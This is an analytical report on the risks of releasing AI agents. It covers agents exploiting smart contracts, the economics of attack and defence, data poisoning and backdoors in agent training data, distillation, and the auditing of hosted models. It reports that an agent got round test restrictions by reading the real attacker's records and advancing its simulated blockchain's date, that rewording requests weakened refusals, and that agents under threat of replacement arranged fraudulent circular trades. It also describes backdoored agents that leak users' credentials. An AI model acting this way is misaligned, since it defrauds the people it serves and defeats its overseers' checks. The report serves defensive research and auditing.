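An experiment by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, shows how easily such tests can go wrong. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason gave 20 past thefts that involved manipulated prices to an ordinary coding agent running GPT-5.4. The agent produced a profitable attack in 10 cases, but the researchers then discovered that it had looked up the real thief's transactions and worked from them. When they blocked access to those records, it succeeded in 2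 cases.

Park and Gleason next wrote guidance for the agent, drawn from the same 20 thefts used in the test, and its score rose to 14. In the six cases where it still failed, the agent correctly identified the flaw but missed a step or wrongly decided that the attack would be unprofitable. In one test it also got round the restrictions by moving its simulated blockchain forward to a date after the theft.

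*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested AI agents on 22 thefts that happened after all the models had been released, to avoid leaked answers. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the team could grade, and the open-weight GLM-5 identified 9 of 21. But when five agents, including these two, had six hours per case to build a profitable attack, all 110 attempts failed.

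This result is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect score two months later. Mythos Preview is a stronger model, and Cheng and colleagues gave it eight tries at each contract. The set-up probably mattered too. In SCONE-bench as first published, the agent starts with a million of the blockchain's own coins and is given the contract's code and balances. Peng and colleagues' agents had to gather more of the information and prepare the tokens for the attack themselves.

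The gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it helps defenders, because an owner can repair the flaw before anyone knows how to use it for theft. That gap was wide in early 2026, but stronger models are closing it if Mythos Preview's score is a fair guide.

Finding flaws is also harder to score than stealing, because a reported flaw can't be checked against a simulated balance. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, checked part of EVMbench and found that at least four of the benchmark's "high severity" flaws could not be exploited. An agent that correctly ignored them would have lost marks. OpenZeppelin and BlockSec, where one of Peng's co-authors works, both sell audits, so they have an interest in showing that people are still needed. But OpenZeppelin explained its reasoning for each disputed flaw, and Peng and colleagues published their data.

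### The break-even model

To ask who gains when both sides have A1, Gervais and Zhou used a simple model with four quantities:

- *r* is the share of contracts that contain an exploitable flaw.
- *V* is the amount a thief can take from a flawed contract.
- *c* is the cost of scanning one contract.
- *b* is the share of *V* that a defender receives for reporting the flaw.

The defender in the model is an outside researcher who reports flaws for a reward, called a bug bounty. The attacker and defender scan the same contracts with the same agent, so each has an even chance of finding a flaw first. Each scan costs *c* whatever it finds, and a contract has a flaw with probability *r*. An attacker who finds the flaw first takes *V*, so the attacker's expected profit per scan is *rV*/2 − *c*. A defender who finds it first collects only a bounty of *bV*, so the defender's expected profit per scan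 is *rbV*/2 − *c*.

Setting each expression to zero gives a break-even value of 2*c*/*r* for the attacker and 2*c*/(*rb*) for the defender. Gervais and Zhou assumed that one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, that a scan costs $3 and that the bounty is 10%, so the attacker breaks even at $6,000 and the defender at $60,000. The attacker spends $3,000 on 1,000 scans to find one flaw worth $6,000, which it wins half the time.

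The difference grows if both sides spend their earnings on more scans. A thief who takes $100,000 can pay for about 33,000 more scans, while a researcher who reports the same flaw gets $10,000, enough for about 3,300. Gervais and Zhou warned that attackers could come to dominate unless bounties rose close to the full value at risk or defensive scanning became about ten times cheaper.

Some of their inputs are rough. They used $3 as a high estimate of the cost of an o3-pro scan, but their own average was $3.59, which would raise the attacker's break-even point to $7,180. They also assumed every scan would find a flaw if one exists, although o3-pro succeeded in only about half its runs. They left out some costs, such as the time people spend checking results. A thief also risks prison, though The Register cited an estimate that only 0.05% of cybercrime leads to enforcement.

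Changing *r* or *c* moves both break-even points but leaves one ten times the other. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the 10% bounty.

### When the defender owns the contract

A project that scans its own contract and finds the flaw first protects the whole of *V* instead of earning a bounty, so *b* is close to 1 and the project breaks even at $6,000, the same value as the attacker. In the interview with The Register, Zhou recommended that projects monitor their own contracts with tools like A1 instead of relying on outsiders to act in good faith. Projects can't use A1 itself unless they rebuild it, but they can use SCONE-bench's harness or Paradigm's auditing agent.

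On Gervais and Zhou's assumptions, if a project and a thief are equally likely to find a flaw first, one $3 scan of a contract holding $1 million prevents an expected loss of $500. The project has to scan only its own code, while the thief must search about 1,000 contracts to find a flaw. The project can also pay for scans as an ordinary business expense, without relying on winnings from earlier flaws.

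A project can also scan before launch, when a thief has nothing to attack. It can then fix many of the flaws that the same agent would later find for a thief, but not all of them, because two runs of one model can give different results. In Gervais and Zhou's A1 tests, o3-pro reproduced 18 of the 36 thefts in the first set of runs and 23 across both sets. A thief who scans more often than the project did, or who uses a newer model, may still find a flaw the project missed.

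The value of *b* is close to 1 only if the people running the project care about their users' losses almost as much as their own. A team that has sold its stake may care little about a theft from the remaining users.

### What the SCONE-bench scan cost

The model can also be tested against an actual search. In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues ran two AI models on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. They had filtered these from more than 9 million, keeping only tokens with public code, recent trading and at least $1,000 available on exchanges. Each AI model found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. The search cost $3,476 with GPT-5, the cheaper of the two, or $1.22 per contract. This was $1,738 per flaw, against average revenue of $1,847, so an attacker with no rival would have made an average of $109 per flaw.

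Two flaws in 2,849 contracts is a rate of 0.07%, close to the 0.1% that Gervais and Zhou assumed. Putting the SCONE-bench figures into their model, a calculation made for this reference and found in neither study, gives a different result for the attacker. In an even race, the attacker gets only one of the two flaws but still pays for every scan. Each captured flaw therefore costs about $3,476 and brings in $1,847, a loss of about $1,629.

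If defenders had scanned the same contracts with the same agent, the search would not have been profitable. But this conclusion rests on only two flaws, and that count is consistent with a true average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 for a search of this size. With seven flaws of the same value, the attacker would pay about $990 for each one captured and make a profit. The result also depends on timing. One of the two flaws was worth about $2,500 when the team tested it but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June. At the June value, the average revenue per flaw would have been about $10,000, well above the attacker's cost.

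Falling prices also help the attacker. With the revenue from the SCONE-bench scan, an attacker in an even race breaks even once the cost of a scan falls to about 65 cents. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount of text a model had to read and write for a successful attack fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of a whole scan fell by the same share, it would be about 36 cents.

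How much an attacker saves by using a cheap open-weight model depends on the attacker's other costs. In A1, Qwen3 cost 3 cents per run and o3-pro cost $3.59. If the attacker has no rivals and one contract in 1,000 is flawed, the attacker would break even on contracts worth about $170 with Qwen3 and about $6,600 with o3-pro, after allowing for Qwen3's lower success rate. Elsewhere in their paper, Gervais and Zhou add $3 of overhead to each scan. This raises the break-even values to about $16,700 for Qwen3 and $12,200 for o3-pro, making the more capable closed model the better buy.

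Scanning the smallest contracts barely saves their owners money either. Based on the SCONE-bench figures, a project that scans before launch spends $1.22 to prevent an expected loss of about $1.30.

### If only one side has the agent

Keeping an agent secret makes the most sense if it means that only defenders have it. The table uses Gervais and Zhou's values for *r*, *c* and *b*. Only the $6,000 for thieves and the $60,000 are their results; the other figures come from applying their method.

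| Who has the agent | Thief breaks even at | Project scanning its own contract breaks even at | Bounty hunter breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves only | $3,000 | cannot scan | cannot scan |
| Defenders only | cannot scan | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Both, in an even race | $6,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 |

If a thief's rivals have the same agent, a contract must hold twice as much value before the thief can profit from scanning it. A release therefore helps projects that lack an agent if thieves already have a comparable one, but it starts a race that would otherwise not have happened if thieves don't.

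Even if only defenders had the agent, it would not protect every contract. Gervais and Zhou estimated how often A1 would have found a working attack before the real theft, using 19 past thefts where they could date the flaw. If defenders had started scanning as soon as the flaw appeared, A1 with o3-pro would have succeeded in time in 46.5% of cases. Starting a day late would have cut this to 27.0%, and a week late to 21.0%. With the open-weight R1, the figures were 14.8%, 8.3% and 6.5%. Their abstract gives 86% to 89% for an immediate start, but that is the chance that a run would finish in time, whether or not it found the flaw.

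About half of the flaws had been open to attack for more than 24 days before thieves first exploited them, but those thieves did not have A1. Thieves with the same agent would probably strike sooner, so defenders would have less time than these estimates allow.

### Will attackers build it anyway?

The case for publishing SCONE-bench depends on the claim that thieves will build such tools whatever researchers do. There is good reason to think capable thieves can build them. A1 needs only six tools, and its evaluation cost less than a new phone. Park and Gleason's agent was an ordinary coding assistant with standard programming software. It sometimes refused to write attacks at first, but rewording the request made it refuse much less often.

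Some thieves may already use AI in this way. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) cites a report by the blockchain security company Halborn, which found signs that someone used an AI assistant in the 2025 theft of more than $120 million from the trading service Balancer. Halborn's evidence is not proof, and an assistant that helps a skilled thief is less capable than an agent that steals on its own.

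Even if skilled attackers build their own agents, many less skilled people may not. A finished harness helps this second group most, and it could increase the number of thieves even if the most skilled learn nothing from it. Publication may also give thieves a tool they would otherwise have needed months to develop, and projects could have used those months to scan and repair their contracts. Xiao and colleagues did not estimate either effect.

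The harness may still add less than the model. When Peng and colleagues ran the same models in different harnesses, the share of flaws detected changed by at most 5 percentage points. Across all the agents they tested, that share ranged from 16.7% to 47.5%. A1 gave every model the same tools, and its success rate ranged from 15.3% to 54.2% depending on the model. On this evidence, someone who already has a basic harness gains more from a stronger model than from a better harness.

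Good instructions could be an exception. Park and Gleason's guidance raised their agent's score from 2 cases to 14, but they wrote it from the same thefts they used in the test, so it might help much less with an unfamiliar contract. Collections of worked attacks can also be used to train models, which goes beyond what a harness does on its own.

The argument that attackers will build such tools anyway is fairly strong for an ordinary harness that defenders can also use. It is weaker for a model with abilities that thieves cannot yet get elsewhere, because training such a model takes far more money and skill than connecting six tools.

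### Flaws that nobody repairs

An attacker needs only to find a flaw and exploit it, but a defender who finds one must also get someone to act. In the SCONE-bench scan, the researchers found both new flaws before any thief had used them. For one contract, they wrote to the developers and got no answer. They were arranging a rescue with security volunteers when an anonymous benevolent hacker moved the money to safety and returned it to its owners. For the other, they could find nobody to contact, and four days later a thief took about $1,000. Xiao and colleagues called the lack of a contact a common problem, because blockchain developers are often anonymous.

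Writing a repair is often easier than installing it. According to Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of the flaws in an EVMbench experiment when it was told which mechanism was broken. Installing a repair can take much longer because developers usually cannot edit a contract once it is on the blockchain. If they did not build in a way to replace or pause it, they have to launch a new contract and persuade users to move their money, and announcing the reason may alert thieves.

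Slow repairs can bring back most of the attacker's advantage, even when the project protects its own money. Suppose that nine times out of ten, thieves take the money before the repair is finished. With *r* at 0.1% and *c* at $3, the thief breaks even at about $3,300 and the project at $30,000. That ninefold difference is almost as large as the one caused by the 10% bounty.

A published agent is therefore most useful to projects that scan before launch, keep someone on duty and can pause a contract quickly. It does most harm to people with money in abandoned contracts, which thieves can use the agent to attack and nobody is left to defend. An average across all contracts would hide this difference. It would also be a poor guide to total losses, since one large contract can hold more money than thousands of small ones.

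*When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* proposes a way to slow attackers who run their own models. Contract code would stay public, but the information needed to judge whether it is safe would be spread across several contracts on the blockchain, so a model could no longer work from the source code alone. Developers would have to build this protection into a contract, so it offers little to contracts that no longer have developers.

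Unlike smart contracts, banks and brokers usually run private code, which costs outsiders more to scan, and they can sometimes recover stolen money. If a bank recovers three-quarters of what a thief takes, the thief's break-even value in an even race rises from $6,000 to $24,000. But banks run software from many suppliers and can be slow to install repairs. Xiao and colleagues expect attackers to point agents at any code that leads to valuable assets. They doubt that keeping code private will protect it for long as agents get better at working out what a program does without its source.

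## Is publishing training data riskier than publishing a model?

A model with published weights already has a skill, while published training data lets other people teach that skill to their own models. Much of the training data for agents consists of trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent doing a task. The invented example below shows an agent paying a supplier's invoice in a simulated bank.

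| Step | What the agent observes | Its reasoning | Its action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The instruction: pay invoice 2207 if it matches our order | I need the invoice first | Open invoice 2207 |
| 2 | Alder Printing, $480, account ending 3391 | I should compare this with the order | Find the order from Alder Printing |
| 3 | 500 leaflets, $480, account on file ending 3391 | The amount and the account both match | Pay $480 to the account ending 3391 |
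| 4 | Payment confirmed | The task is finished | Tell the user that the invoice is paid |

A program then confirms that $480 reached the right account in the simulated bank and labels the record a success. *Agent Data Protocol* (Song, Ramaneti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common format with much the same layout, in which observations and actions alternate and each action can include an explanation.

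### From records to a new agent

Developers first collect attempts, often by having a strong "teacher" model try many tasks, and then discard the failures. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a teacher attempt 500 simulated customer-service tasks ten times each, which produced 4,000 successful examples.

In the next stage, fine-tuning, the new model receives everything up to a given step, and training adjusts its weights to make the recorded action more likely. From the record above, it would learn to look up the order before paying. Finally, the model practises on tasks by itself, and a program rewards each success. Three rounds of practice on 200 tasks raised the success rate of one of Boisvert and colleagues' models from 35% to 45%.

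The filter and the reward usually depend only on the result. If the agent had paid the invoice correctly but also sent the company's bank details to a stranger, the payment check would still have recorded a success.

### Two public collections

Song and colleagues converted 13 existing datasets to their format and published the resulting 1.3 million or so trajectories. Most of them are closer to single questions and answers than to multi-step tasks. About 1.05 million come from one synthetic dataset and average 1.3 rounds of interaction, and another 100,000 have only one round. The remaining 114,000 or so come from datasets in which the agent typically works through several steps.

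Training on a sample of the collection still had a large effect. It raised the share of problems solved in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 0.4% to 20.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 2.2% to 40.3% for one with 32 billion.

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) released 100,000 training examples, along with the models and the software that produced the data. Training on these examples raised the average score of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B across seven agent tests from 22.8% to 44.8%. On a financial research test that the team had not used while developing the data, the score rose from 9.3% to 44.0%. That test covers financial analysis, so the gain may not extend to making payments or attacking contracts.

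Far smaller sets can also improve a model. SWE-Gym contains fewer than 500 successful software-repair trajectories. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 14 percentage points, while Song and colleagues list a 10-point gain from a higher starting score.

Training on such data is also cheap. Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 trajectories in 160 hours on one advanced chip, which would cost $480 at an assumed $3 an hour.

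### What the data adds to the weights

Other people can use published data to rebuild the skill in a different model, including one that did not exist when the data came out. A dataset can therefore become more valuable after publication. Models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on Song and colleagues' data scored 20.2%, 34.4% and 40.3% on software repair. On a test of using websites, however, the larger models scored only slightly higher than the smallest, at 21.0%, 22.2% and 22.9% in order of size.

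Training data also lets outsiders study how a model came to behave as it does. Raoof and colleagues point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its V4 model with a paper of more than 50 pages, but described the training data in two paragraphs. If a payment agent built on such a model doesn't check the supplier's account, its users can train it to behave better, but they can't find the training records that caused the problem. With the data, they could delete or correct those records and retrain the model.

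Defenders can use trajectories to build separate safeguards. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) annotated about 2,300 trajectories, marking the mistake that caused each failure. They used these to train a small model that monitors other agents and flags the first such mistake. It located errors more accurately than much larger general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1. The tasks were in mathematics, programming and general agent work, so a payment monitor would need examples of payments going wrong.

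Withholding the training data does not stop the skill from spreading once the weights are public. Anyone can run the model on new tasks, keep the successful attempts and train another model on them. This works best where a program can easily check success, as it can for a theft from a simulated contract. It works poorly for tasks the model almost never completes.

### Published records of theft and fraud

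DeFiHackLabs is a public catalogue of past thefts from smart contracts. Its entries include code that replays an attack on a private copy of the blockchain. Xiao and colleagues drew on it for the 405 contracts in SCONE-bench.

A replay can serve as a defensive test. A developer whose lending contract resembles one that thieves robbed can adapt the attack, run it against their own contract before launch, and fix the flaw if the attack succeeds. Rerunning the test after each change would show whether the flaw had returned.

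An attacker can study or adapt the working attacks in the catalogue. Developers often copy one another's contracts, so a flaw that thieves have already used in one contract may remain in another. The replays contain finished attacks without an agent's intermediate steps, but an agent that repeats the thefts in a simulation can produce those steps. The catalogue is therefore more useful to a thief than a written description of the same thefts would be. But the thefts are already on public blockchains, where a skilled attacker can reconstruct them, and a successful thief could pay for that work more easily than a small project could.

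Accounting fraud raises the same problem in a milder form. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) simulated a coffee trade in which AI agents run six firms that compete and trade with each other. In one experiment, they told the agents running two rival roasters to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days or be replaced. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster and sometimes arranged circular trades with its rival. In one case, each sold the other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, so that both could record $30,000 of revenue.

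Inflated trades of this kind happened in all three runs where the rival was another copy of GPT-6 Astra, all three with the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, and two of three with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time.

Sugiura and colleagues published the full trajectories, including the agents' reasoning and messages to each other, so that developers could test and monitor for such behaviour. They judged the risk of misuse low because the schemes are well known from human fraud and "require no new capability".

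This reasoning is persuasive for circular trades, which auditors have long known about. A fraudster could train an agent on the negotiations but would gain little, since GPT-6 Astra proposed the scheme without such training and an open-weight model readily joined in. The records also contain Claude's refusals, which a developer could use to train an agent to decline. The argument would be weaker for a working attack on a contract that still holds money, because the details of the attack may be new to most thieves.

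### Poisoned records

Public data can also harm the people who download it. In data poisoning, someone plants examples in a dataset so that models trained on it learn an unwanted behaviour, such as a backdoor. A poisoned invoice agent might pay every supplier correctly but leak the company's bank details whenever a certain phrase appears on an invoice.

Boisvert and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop and on simulated websites. Their backdoors made an agent send private information to an outside server. In the shop, they mixed poisoned records with about 4,000 clean ones:

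| Poisoned records | Share | How often the backdoor worked |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 0% |
| 80 | 2% | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 97% |

On the websites, the backdoor worked 99% of the time with a 1% share of poisoned records, but that share was 454 records from a much larger dataset. The share alone is therefore a poor guide to the danger.

Larger models were no safer. With 5% of the shop data poisoned, the backdoor worked 47% of the time in a 3-billion-parameter model and more than 99% of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The team also trained more heavily poisoned models further on clean airline customer-service records and general examples of tool use, but the backdoor still worked over 90% of the time. Training with rewards had almost no effect on the backdoor either, since the agent could leak information and still complete its task.

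Someone can poison a dataset without having access to it. In another experiment, the team hid instructions where the teacher would encounter them while collecting data. The teacher followed them, and its bad actions entered the training records. After training on the shop records, 5% of them poisoned, an agent leaked information every time it encountered those instructions, up from 17% of the time before training. Its success at ordinary tasks also rose, from 23% to 44%, so a developer who checked only that score would have thought the data was good.

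Screening the data helped little. Four off-the-shelf safety models each caught less than 8% of the records that the team had planted directly. One of them caught 69% of the poisoned website records that contained hidden instructions, but it would still have missed more records than the smallest number that had any effect in the direct-poisoning tests.

A backdoor that diverts money might be easier to notice than one that leaks information, because a supplier who has not been paid will complain. The agent may also fail at its normal work. When the team trained an agent to go to an attacker's website instead, it did so 69% of the time but completed only 5% of its tasks.

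Diluting poisoned data with clean data can make the problem worse. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a harmless behaviour. The researchers told an 8-billion-parameter model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on those lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, which reduced the poisoned share to less than 5%. A copy trained on the mix answered in German 72% of the time if a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

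Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists helped the model connect the behaviour with the name. The name and the number task always appeared together in the poisoned data, and training tended to link German with the task. The clean data contained the same task without German, so the name became the better explanation for the German. Their simple statistical model of this process, with constants chosen for illustration, gives about 3% of the full effect without the clean lists and 76% with them, close to the pattern in the experiment.

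The team also tested a harmful behaviour, using records of a model cheating on its tasks. After training on those records alone, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under a prompt that encouraged cheating, compared with 4.3% without this training. When the cheating records made up 20% of a mixture with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7%.

Clarke and colleagues used two small language models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and no trajectories from agents that handle money. The clean data generally had to resemble the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the models produced no German at all. But pooling similar datasets, as Song and colleagues did, is a normal way to train agents. A dataset that seems harmless when tested alone could still be harmful in the mixture, so developers need to test the final model, even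 though a backdoor is hard to find without knowing its trigger.

### Real people's transactions

Training data from simulated shops and invented invoices exposes nobody's finances. A bank or broker that runs an agent for its customers could collect more realistic records, but each might contain a balance, a purchase, the reason for it and the recipient's name. Even the simulated shop records in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments included addresses and card numbers. One screening model flagged 52% of the harmless records, largely because of such details.

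Removing names may not be enough to protect customers' privacy, especially for cryptocurrency. Suppose a published trajectory contains no name or wallet address but records a payment of 1,240.57 USDC at 14:02 on a certain day. Anyone can search the blockchain for that payment, find the sender's address and read its other transactions. The trajectory may also link that address to details that aren't on the blockchain, such as the customer's instruction to sell because of a medical bill. Rounding the amounts and shifting the times would make the payment harder to identify, but would also make the data less useful for studying trades.

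Researchers already have to decide which details to publish. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents registered under one identity standard. Liu published the addresses of the wallets that own the agents but removed email addresses from the list of services they offer. The wallet addresses were already public, but collecting them makes it easy to see that 394 wallets owned all 10,000 agents and that ten of those wallets owned just over half. The dataset contains registrations and ratings, which are less revealing than a customer's conversations with a trading agent.

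Consent is harder to obtain for a transaction than for a recording of one person's work. The annotators who recorded web tasks for Ai2's MolmoWeb took part knowingly. If a bank's customer agrees to share the record of an invoice payment, the supplier named in it has not agreed. A trader may also consent without realising that the records reveal a strategy that others can copy or trade against. Nobody can reliably withdraw consent once strangers have downloaded the data. Publishing only the weights reduces these risks but does not remove them, because models sometimes memorise and repeat parts of their training data.

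### Learning from a closed model's answers

Even if a developer keeps both weights and data secret, competitors can copy part of a model's skill through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Researchers do this routinely. *OpenThoughts-Agent* mostly used an open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-4.7, as the teacher in its experiments, while *OffSeeker* (2026) describes 33,000 filtered trajectories collected from proprietary models to train a web research agent. The trajectories that Sugiura and colleagues published also include work by closed models, and anyone can now use that work as examples.

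Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in July 2026, when the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot tapped Anthropic’s Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026) quotes him as calling "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" unacceptable. He also said that legitimate distillation plays a vital role in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

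Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to do the research, distillation, training and release in 15 days. Xia joked that this would be a Guinness World Record, according to the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 (*白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reported that China also rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and others highlighted K3's technical innovations.

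Xia's timeline is a good reason to doubt that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's outputs from the start. It doesn't rule out a short period of fine-tuning on them near the end.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's uneven abilities support the accusation. K3 did well on general tests, but on ExploitBench it scored less than half as high as the leading US models with their safeguards off. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill for a model to learn from. The gap is weak evidence, though, because Chinese models had trailed American ones at hacking since at least early 2025.

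If The Decoder is right about how distillation works, the filters on a closed model can keep models trained on its outputs from learning some dangerous skills. Publishing trajectories of successful attacks would undo that protection, even if the model that produced them stayed closed, because developers could train on them directly.

### Weights, data or both

| What the developer publishes | What it adds for thieves | What it adds for defenders and researchers | Main risk to others |
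|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | A skill they can use at once, and a way to generate more training data | A model they can run privately and test | Users may inherit a backdoor and cannot trace its source |
| Data only | Examples for teaching the skill to another model, after some work and expense | Material for studying behaviour, correcting errors and training monitors | Records may expose customers or poison other people's models |
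| Both | Immediate use, plus an easier route to improved versions | The best chance to trace a behaviour, remove its source and retrain | All of the above |

If an agent can already steal, publishing its weights is usually riskier than publishing ordinary training data, because a thief can use the weights immediately. Publishing the data as well mainly helps people who want to understand or repair the agent.

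Publishing training data can be riskier than publishing a model if the data contains something the model cannot easily reproduce. A weak model released with thousands of successful attacks on smart contracts may be of little use to a thief, but the attacks could help train a much stronger model next year. Publishing real customers' transactions can also harm those customers, even if nobody trains a model on the data.

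## What can outsiders check in a released agent that they cannot check in a closed one?

Suppose a firm lets an agent pay its invoices. Published weights help an outside auditor examine the model, and published training data helps explain its behaviour. Neither records the agent's payments, so the auditor also needs logs of its actions.

### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each word. White-box access covers the weights and everything the model computes from them, and allows fine-tuning. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and uses the system, including training data, code and internal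 test results.

An auditor can't test every possible input, so an invoice agent might pay 10,000 test invoices correctly and still mishandle one from a supplier the auditor never thought to try. Queries also don't show whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer who knows the test cases can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. The model's explanations are unreliable too, because they may not match how it reached its answers.

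With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a mistake. Fine-tuning can reveal skills that the model's refusals hide. Casper and colleagues also describe testing whether a model panders to users' political views. If no program could detect from the model's internal state whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of neutral answers.

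Queries still matter because they show how the complete system behaves in practice. For this reason, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit.

| Evidence | What the model is | How it was made | What it did with the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | How it responds to the inputs tried, and whether its habits match the claimed model's | Almost nothing | What it would do now in a similar case |
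| Weights | Its exact identity, concealed skills and some hidden behaviour | Signs of retraining, but not the material used | Whether it would repeat a decision, if someone saved the full input |
| Training data and code | Behaviours worth testing for | Sources, errors and planted records, and the effect of removing them | Nothing |
| Action logs | Whether it behaves as expected in use | Nothing | Instructions, tool calls and results |

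### Which model is running?

Someone who downloads a model can check that the file is exactly the one the publisher released, by computing a short code from it and comparing that code with the one the publisher lists. A customer of a hosted service can't do this, even if the service claims to run an open-weight model. A provider can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model, and *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that no single answer would reveal the switch.

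*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models, in which 11 gave answers that differed from those of the reference copy. This doesn't prove fraud, because a provider may have compressed the model to save memory. But the paper also mentions a reseller's service that answered requests for GPT-5 with the much smaller GLM-4-9B. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found evidence of false claims at some resellers, which attract customers who can't afford or access the official services.

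Wang and colleagues' test identifies a model by the tools it chooses. Each of 20 requests offers several tools that would work equally well, such as three calendars. The auditor sends each request 50 times to the service being checked and 50 times to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the choices.

Suppose that for one request the trusted copy picks the three calendars 40, 8 and 2 times, while the service picks them 25, 20 and 5 times. The shares are 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04 for the copy and 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 for the service. Squaring the three differences and adding them gives a distance of about 0.15. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor repeatedly splits the 100 choices at random into two groups of 50 and recalculates the distance. The random groups would typically be about 0.02 apart, so the service is probably running something other than the trusted copy. The full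 test combines all 20 requests and reports a mismatch if the real distance is larger than 95% of the random ones.

The test told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models and raised no false alarms when comparing a model with itself. Providers often add their own instructions to a customer's request, which can make an honest service look dishonest. In that situation, the test raised false alarms 7% of the time, compared with 67% and 53% for two tests that examine the model's text.

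Sending the service the 1,000 requests for this kind of check would cost about $1, assuming each used 1,000 text tokens (words or pieces of words) at $1 per million tokens. The auditor would also have to run the trusted copy and repeat the check from time to time in case the provider later changed models.

A provider may still escape detection by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If it diverts one request in ten, only about 20 of 200 test answers come from that model. *API-TAIL* reports that rival tests could not detect a switch this small once they allowed for the same range of settings an honest provider might use. Its own method looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the claimed model at any randomness setting. *CertClaim* (2026) warns that a legitimate change in a provider's instructions or settings could also alter the tool choices that Wang and colleagues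 measure.

Open weights make these checks more independent, because an auditor can run the trusted copy without the developer's help. With a closed model, the auditor can only compare against the developer's official service, so the test can expose a dishonest reseller but not a developer that has quietly changed its own model.

Stronger guarantees are possible in principle. A secure chip can sign a statement of which weights it has loaded, and a cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer. But outsiders have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and generating the proof takes far more computing than generating the answer.

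An agent's behavior also depends on the harness around its model. *Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 in different harnesses on 67 tasks that involved checking companies' financial filings. Its accuracy ranged from 15.92% to 46.77%, depending on the harness. An auditor therefore needs to examine the harness too, including its approval rules and spending limits.

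### Looking for hidden behaviour

An agent may pass ordinary tests and still contain a backdoor. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained small agents that worked normally until a chosen year and then leaked the user's credentials while carrying on with the requested task. The agents' replies never mentioned the leak in the main test, and standard safety and factuality tests did not distinguish them from clean agents. Three other checks did:

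| Check | What the auditor needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect each tool call before it runs | The tool calls | Caught every leak, with false alarms on 1.73% of legitimate calls |
| Make the model's output more random and watch for a leak | The weights and a way to recognise the leak | At the highest setting, the leak appeared in 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, and never with a clean model |
| Measure how far training moved the weights | The starting model and the training recipe, to build a clean model for comparison | The backdoored models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as the clean ones |

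The tool-call check doesn't require the model's weights, so it can also protect the user of a closed agent if the user's own software carries out the calls. For payments, it could compare each recipient with a list of approved accounts. If an agent made 1,000 legitimate calls a day, the check would raise about 17 false alarms for someone to review. Pallakonda and colleagues tested only one kind of leak, in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and two of the checks relied on knowing what to look for or how the publisher had trained the model.

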